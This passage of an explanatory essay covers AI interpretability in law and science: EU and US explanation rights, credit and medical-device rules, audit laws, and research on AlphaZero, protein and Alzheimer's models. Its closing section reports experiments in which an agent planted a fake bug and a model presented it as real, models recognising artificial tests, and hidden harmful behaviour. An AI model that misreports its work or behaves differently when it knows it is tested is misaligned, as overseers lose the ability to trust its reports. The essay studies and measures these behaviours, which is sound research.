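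The Omnibus also helps with outcome audits by letting developers and users of AI process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The lender in Alcarva's study had to rely on surnames and postcodes because it had no record of ethnicity. Auditors also need ethnicity labels to train a probe for it or to find a direction to remove.

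### What counts as an explanation in Europe?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III systems, including credit scoring, but not medical devices as such. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the high-risk category on which the right depends, so most people will probably have little use for the right before December 2027.

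European data-protection law already gives people a similar right when a decision is fully automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The company could, for instance, tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If it claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the relevant authority or court, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

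The court's example is essentially a counterfactual explanation. Current tools can produce one from a model's scores alone, provided the changed data describe a person who could exist. An activation map or a list of sparse autoencoder features would probably fail the test, because an ordinary applicant could not understand it.

### The Commission's power to inspect general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties mainly require evidence of how the model behaves.

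The Commission has broader powers to investigate. It can request documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. This wording seems broad enough to cover activations, which would let experts use probes or activation patching.

The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office similar powers over many systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect the company's premises, appoint outside auditors, and order the company to provide access and explanations. If it finds a breach, it can recover the full cost of its work from the company, which partly answers the objection about cost. These powers do not cover medical devices or AI that financial institutions provide under the supervision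 of financial authorities, so national authorities would examine a bank's credit model.

Internal evidence would probably be most useful in an official investigation. The law does not require the Commission to find a mechanism, but investigators could use one to decide which behaviour to test.

### American banks and their credit models

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives people a right to know the specific reasons a lender refused them credit. Because this right is in a statute, a regulator cannot cancel it by withdrawing guidance. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. According to the regulation's official commentary, these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a reason such as "length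 of employment" can be enough.

Bank supervisors care more about whether a model works. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. The new guidance recommends that banks check whether a model's design is sound, compare its outputs with real outcomes and monitor it in use. Evaluating the theory behind a model may be impractical for a neural network, and the guidance mentions "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as alternatives.

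A probe or an intervention on a credit model's activations could serve as one of these measures, but so could Shapley values or a comparison with a simpler model. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It creates no enforceable standards, although supervisors can still act against a bank that breaks the law or takes unsafe risks.

The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it covers a neural network that scores loan applicants but not language models such as those in the Barclays and Discover experiments. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces a plan to request public comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on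 examining credit-scoring models, so American bank examiners now have less specific advice on these models.

Banks often buy their models from vendors. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a vendor may withhold the code, data or method, but still recommends that the bank learn about the model's design and performance. A bank with only black-box access could test the model's results and calculate counterfactuals, but it could not check a vendor's claim about a neuron.

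### A neuron description as the reason for a refusal

Suppose an American lender uses a neural network to score applicants from their bank records, and approves those who score 60 or more. One applicant scores 52. Neuron 214 is unusually active for her, and an automated tool has labelled this neuron "irregular income" based on its exemplars. The lender wants to give "irregular income" as its reason for rejecting her.

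The label comes from other people's records, so the lender first has to check whether it fits hers. She receives a part-time salary of $1,400 and a Social Security payment of $1,100 on time every month, so her income is not irregular. The lender then tests what affected the score.

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| None | 52 |
| Reduce her debt payments to a typical level | 54 |
| Set neuron 214 to its typical activation | 61 |
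| Record the $1,100 as salary, with the same amount and dates | 61 |

The neuron affected the decision, since resetting it would have got her the loan. But the last change also brings the neuron down to its typical activation. For this applicant, it was responding to the source of her income. The tool may have produced the label "irregular income" because many of the exemplars combined benefit payments with uneven wages.

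A refusal notice that repeated the tool's label would be false. It would also hide possible discrimination, which is a more serious problem. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against people because their income comes from public assistance, and Regulation B counts Social Security as public assistance. The lender may consider how likely an income is to continue, but marking down a steady payment because of its source would be hard to defend. The lender should investigate the model before sending any notice.

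Resetting the neuron gives an auditor good evidence, but it doesn't give the applicant a useful reason, because she cannot change a neuron and does not know what it stands for. The test in which her benefit was recorded as salary is much closer to what Regulation B and the European court require, and it needed only the model's scores. The neuron was useful because its doubtful label led the lender to try that test.

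If resetting the neuron had raised the score only to 53, and lower debt payments had raised it to 63, the proper reason for the refusal would have been her debts. The neuron would still have been highly active, but that would have been irrelevant. A refusal notice therefore needs more than an accurate description of what activates a neuron. The lender must also show that the neuron changed this decision, and name the facts in the application that activated it.

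### The FDA and AI-enabled medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on sale. American law requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and many devices qualify because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A developer can meet either standard without explaining how its model works. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that developers of AI-enabled devices describe the model and its data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, and plan to monitor the device in use.

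Ghassemi and colleagues took a similar approach, preferring thorough testing to explanations of individual diagnoses. Internal evidence could still improve the tests. If auditors found that a chest X-ray model responded to side markers, the developer could test it on images without them.

In one part of US law, explanation affects whether software is regulated. Some software that advises doctors is not a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Congress excluded software that analyses medical images from this exemption, so a heat map or a neuron description would not exempt an X-ray classifier from FDA oversight.

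Repairing an approved device by setting a feature to zero changes the device, and may require a new review. Since 2022, the law has allowed a developer to get certain changes approved in advance if it submits a plan describing them and how it will test them. A developer could include the removal of a known shortcut in such a plan, but would have trouble describing a shortcut it had not yet found.

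### Independent audits in Illinois and California

The oldest of these audit laws is New York City's, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit comparing selection rates between groups. The hypothetical employer's ratio of 0.72 is the kind of figure such an audit produces, but the auditor does not have to find its cause, which in that example was blurred recordings.

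In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, Senate Bill 315, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Annual audits begin a year later or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Each company must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance.

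This is mainly an audit of the organisation. A company could pass by carrying out the tests it had promised, even if those tests were poor at finding hidden behaviour. Internal evidence would matter if the company had promised it in its framework. For example, if the company had promised to check activations for signs that a model recognises when it is being tested, the auditor would have to confirm that it had done so. The auditor would also need to repeat some of the work to judge whether the results were sound.

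The law may give auditors enough access to do this. The company must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Whether these include weights or activations will depend on what the audit has to establish. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the company may restrict note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets and security. This arrangement resembles the on-site access that Casper and colleagues propose. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

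Outsiders will find it harder to check the findings. DLA Piper (2026) points out that companies must keep the unredacted audit reports for as long as they deploy a model and for five years afterwards, but that no state body has an explicit right to see them. A company might state in its published summary that internal tests found no deception, but leave out the experiments, the controls and the number of planted faults that the tools missed.

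California has started by regulating AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. He also signed Senate Bill 813, which covers how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes minimum standards for AI audits that other state laws require. Such a registry can exclude an auditor with a conflict of interest, but it does not determine which interpretability methods are good enough.

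Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which come from financial auditing. These standards require enough relevant and reliable evidence to support the conclusion. An auditor can confirm a bank balance by writing to the bank, but there is no such routine for confirming that a feature represents concealment. An auditor who relied on such a feature would have to show that it reappears when the sparse autoencoder is trained again, that changing it alters the model's behaviour, and that changing unrelated features does not have the same effect.

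## Can studying a model's mechanisms also produce scientific knowledge?

An auditor needs only good evidence that a feature affects a model's decisions. A researcher who wants to learn about disease or perception must also show that the feature matches something outside the model.

Suppose a classifier predicts anaemia from photographs of eyes, and researchers find that it relies on the colour of the inner eyelid. This finding is knowledge about the model. It is also knowledge about the world if blood tests on new patients show that people with paler eyelids have less haemoglobin. To learn about intelligence in general, researchers would need more, such as evidence that human brains and unrelated networks detect colour by the same kind of calculation. MIT CSAIL's argument for interpretability is about intelligence, but most of the reported discoveries are about the world, in medicine, chess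 and biology.

### Eye makeup, enlarged hearts and the retina

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, looked for visual signs that doctors might have missed. Their method has four steps:

1. They trained classifiers for eight tasks, using photographs of the outer eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. They continued only with classifiers that had an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, because a poor classifier would have little to reveal.
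2. They trained an image generator to reproduce the pictures without changing the classifier's output. The generator's internal settings therefore had to capture whatever the classifier was using.
3. A program raised and lowered each setting by a fixed amount and recorded the classifier's response. It ranked the settings by the share of images in which the prediction changed by more than 0.15.
4. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists studied pictures in which only one setting had changed, and proposed explanations.

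Changing one attribute at a time addresses a weakness of the dermatology audit, where an obvious difference between two pictures could distract the doctors from a subtle one.

| Attribute | What the classifier predicted | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Abnormal chest X-ray | A recognised sign of disease |
| Underexposed image | Abnormal chest X-ray | The way staff took the X-ray |
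| Eye makeup | Low haemoglobin | A social pattern, not a sign of anaemia |
| Certain differences in the retina | Self-reported sex | Possibly unknown anatomy |

Makeup probably works as a cue because women are more likely than men to wear it and to have low haemoglobin. An enlarged heart also changes the prediction, so the panel could not distinguish the two cues from the generated pictures alone and had to use medical and social knowledge.

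Medical research had already confirmed the recognised signs, so they served as a check on the method. The classifier's success on new photographs is good evidence that the retina contains information about sex. But Lang and colleagues offer the particular differences as hypotheses for further research, and say they did not design the method to infer causes. Other researchers could confirm a difference by measuring it directly in photographs of men and women of similar age, taken with a range of cameras.

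### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers a quicker test, because players can try an idea on the board. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that people did not already have.

They represented each concept as a direction, v, and solved

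minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept

The L1 norm favours directions that involve few neurons. Some concepts apply to a single position and others to a plan over several moves. To find plans, the method also used AlphaZero's search through possible continuations.

The researchers then applied two filters. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in the activations for AlphaZero's games but missing from those for human games. They also checked whether a second AI agent, which did not know the concept, could learn it and use it to solve a task.

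Finally, the researchers turned the concepts into puzzles for four top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture on the kingside with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four got better at finding the moves it would choose, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them.

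The grandmasters' improvement is better evidence of new knowledge than a label on a feature, because people learned something they could use. However, Schut and colleagues compared the players with their own earlier performance, so practice with the puzzles may explain some of the improvement. The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero. AlphaZero plays better than people do and usually chooses good moves, but a separate chess engine would more independently check whether each move was stronger. It would also be useful to know whether the grandmasters later won more games with these ideas.

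### Missing labels in protein databases

Biologists' databases record what different parts of a protein do, but many entries are incomplete. *InterPLM* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. Some of the resulting features match the databases' labels. A language model then generates possible descriptions for other features that are consistent but match no label.

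*InterPLM* reports that features can fill in missing labels in a protein database. For example, if a feature is active on 50 proteins and the database lists the same binding site in 48 of them, the other two may have the site as well, and biologists would know how to check. The paper also reports "potentially new protein motifs", which are harder to confirm because nobody knows in advance what they do. A pattern might have no function and recur only because the proteins share an ancestor. To test this, a laboratory could alter that part of a protein and measure whether the protein still works.

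The features can also steer ESM-2 to generate particular kinds of sequence, which shows that they affect the model. But a real protein might not behave as the model predicts, so the work offers biologists candidates to test, and its claim about new motifs is suitably cautious.

### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The most ambitious medical claim comes from the interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente. Prima Mente built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and its methylation, the attachment of small chemical groups to DNA. A classifier built on Pleiades recognised people with Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood.

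Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the researchers looked for the cue the classifier used. Probes could read both methylation and fragment length from the activations, but this did not show whether the classifier used either. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length. This was surprising because earlier work on Alzheimer's had focused on methylation.

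They then built a much simpler model that did not need Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome:

7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate measures

The researchers drew 100 random resamples of the training data, which came from 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. They kept the 11 measures that proved useful in at least 90 of the resamples, combined them into a score with logistic regression, and tested it on 25 people from another cohort.

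| Information used | AUC in the test cohort | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

With so few people, these figures are very uncertain. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, the AUC would depend on 12 × 13 = 156 pairs, each with one patient and one healthy person. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change 13 of those pairs and lower the AUC by 0.08.

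Goodfire calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering such a model on its *Life Sciences* page, but describes it as an early proof of concept in its research post. The test participants came from a separate cohort, but the same team analysed their data, so the test was not an independent confirmation. Goodfire says validation in larger cohorts is under way.

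*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that the model's developers used a proprietary dataset, so outsiders could not easily retrain it, but they could measure fragment lengths in their own patients. Cancer researchers already do this, and their work helped the team choose its measures. Someone might therefore have tried fragment length for Alzheimer's without looking inside a model, although Goodfire's analysis gave a reason to try it before many other possibilities.

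### Disease or delay?

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could reflect the disease or some artefact of data collection. For example, blood cells that break down in a stored tube release longer pieces of DNA. If the patients' tubes had sat longer than the healthy participants', fragment lengths could differ for a reason unrelated to Alzheimer's.

| Test | If the disease changes the fragments | If the delay does |
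|---|---|---|
| Set the length features to zero | Predictions get worse | Predictions get worse |
| Process everyone's blood after the same delay | The groups still differ | The difference disappears |
| Split healthy people's samples and delay one half | The two halves get similar scores | The delayed half looks more like Alzheimer's |

The experiment inside the model gives the same result whether the cue came from the disease or from the delay. Only the experiments on blood can distinguish a discovery, which a biologist would want to study, from a shortcut, which a hospital would want to remove.

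The existing results rule out some artefacts. The team replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's genome regions, so a fault that lengthened all fragments equally would have no effect, though one that affected some regions more than others still could. The score also recognised Parkinson's disease no better than chance (AUC 0.51), which suggests that it does not simply detect neurological illness. The second cohort makes a fault specific to the first less likely, but patients' blood could have been handled differently from other people's in both. The COVID-19 audit similarly found shortcuts that still worked at a new hospital.

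### Prediction without understanding

Even if fragment length reflects Alzheimer's, the classifier doesn't show why. The fragments might be shorter because certain cells die in a different way, or because the disease changes how DNA is packed. Goodfire looked for a link to biology in the shape of the model's internal representation of length. It reports unusual curvature near 147 base pairs, the length of DNA wrapped around one protein core, and near 167, the length with a connecting piece included. But the post describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one place and a peak in another, so this evidence needs clarifying before anyone builds on it.

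A cue can be useful before anyone can explain it. Doctors could use a reliable blood test while biologists were still working out why it worked. But the test's reliability would not show that changing the fragments it measures would help a patient, because the fragments may be an effect of the disease rather than a cause.

A chess player could likewise learn to guess AlphaZero's moves from the look of a position without knowing the reason for them. The grandmasters' scores alone could not show whether they had understood the plans, so their comments are important evidence.

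### Experiments that neuroscientists cannot do

Artificial networks are attractive for studying intelligence because researchers can experiment on them freely. MIT CSAIL points out that manipulating individual neurons in a person's brain to study perception would be far too invasive. In an artificial network, a researcher can repeat such an experiment on one neuron after another. Researchers have recorded single human neurons, including one that responded to Halle Berry, but usually in patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes for medical reasons.

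A result from a network may not apply to a brain. Rott Shaham hopes to use an agent like MAIA to run experiments on human perception, which would allow a direct comparison. For instance, if an agent found that a network confused two textures, researchers could check whether people confused them too.

### Claude's unspoken words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic made a much broader comparison with the brain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work without our awareness. We can report a piece of information and reason with it when it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can read. The researchers looked for a similar workspace in language models, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

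Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations, h, would affect the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word scores = W · norm(J h)

W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into word scores, and "norm" rescales the activations first. The average matters because an activation may lead to a word in one text by coincidence.

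Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives an example of why later words matter, not only the next one. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves the concept of basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The J-lens can detect the concept because it may well come up later in the model's output.

In one experiment, Claude had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The J-lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither appeared in the output. The researchers call the set of words active at any point the J-space. It usually contains no more than about 25 words and accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

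The researchers tested whether the small part of Claude's representation in the J-space has a special role. They asked Claude to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. Before Claude answered, they changed part of its representation of that item to match another item. When they changed only the part in the J-space, the new item entered Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Changing the rest by the same amount succeeded in 5% of trials, even though the rest contained about 93% of the variation.

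Automatic tasks seem to depend on the J-space much less. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, Claude said the passage was in French. But when asked to continue it, Claude still wrote in Spanish.

### Is it the same kind of workspace?

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) are mostly favourable, but they identify several differences between language models and the brain. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, so the finding also supports their own work.

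One difference is how information enters the workspace. In the brain, a faint stimulus that crosses a threshold sets off a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity called ignition. Dehaene and Naccache consider ignition not yet fully demonstrated in Claude, and suggest showing a model images of gradually increasing contrast to see whether the J-space switches on abruptly. Later analyses did find that ambiguous information quickly settles into one interpretation.

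The J-space also differs from human working memory in capacity, holding 25 words compared with about three or four items. But many of those words overlap in meaning, and a later estimate put the number of separate ideas at about six. The brain sustains a thought through loops between regions, whereas Claude's activations pass through the layers once for each word. Each word Claude produces is fed back into the model, which may partly serve the same purpose as those loops.

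Patrick Butlin and three colleagues raise a more basic question in the same collection. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations, but are not convinced that these form one unified stream. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for writing, with little connection between them. The J-lens picks out directions that affect the output, so their unusual influence does not prove that they share a mechanism. The Anthropic team also did not show that Claude has the separate specialised modules that the original theory describes.

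The finding about the model itself has some independent support. Nanda repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and found the evidence for an internal working memory convincing. He was less sure of the finer details and took no firm position on the comparison with the brain.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems may converge on this kind of structure when they face similar demands. That would be knowledge about intelligence in general, but language models are not a fully independent case because they learn from text written by people. Some of the resemblance could come from imitating how people describe their reasoning. A stronger test would use systems that had never learned from human language.

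The comparison could also lead to new experiments on brains. Claude's workspace uses overlapping directions in ordinary neurons, while the original theory predicts that the brain has specialised workspace neurons. Dehaene and Naccache propose checking recordings from the prefrontal cortex for a code like Claude's. This test could produce knowledge about the brain even if it found no such code.

Neither the J-space experiments nor the commentaries settle whether Claude has subjective experiences. The theory concerns access to information, and researchers disagree about whether consciousness requires anything more.

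### From a theory of the brain to safer behaviour

The workspace study also directly tests the claim that understanding mechanisms serves both science and safety. If Claude reasons with words it might later say, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through various tasks, added a question such as what the most honest action would be, and trained it on suitable answers but not on the actions themselves. They then gave it 27 long records in which an agent had looked for software bugs, found none and planted one in the code. Haiku had to write a progress report. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 meant admitting the fabrication and 1 meant presenting the bug as real.

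After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more active in the J-space. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22, while removing them from the untrained model left its score at 0.25. This is good evidence that the training worked largely through those directions. On a second test, about deceptive instructions, removing directions in the same way reversed only part of the improvement. The main comparison was with the model before training, so it is unclear whether ordinary training on honest reports would have worked as well.

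A theory of the brain suggested what to look for, but the method relies on a fact about Claude, so it would work just as well if the comparison with the brain were wrong.

The J-lens may also help auditors directly. In safety tests, it revealed words such as "fake", which showed that Claude had recognised an artificial situation, and suppressing these words sometimes brought out hidden harmful behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the words included "secretly" and "trick". Nanda expects the tool to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to raise many false alarms. It can also miss things, because it works best for concepts with one-word names and because a harmful habit that had become automatic might never enter the J-space.
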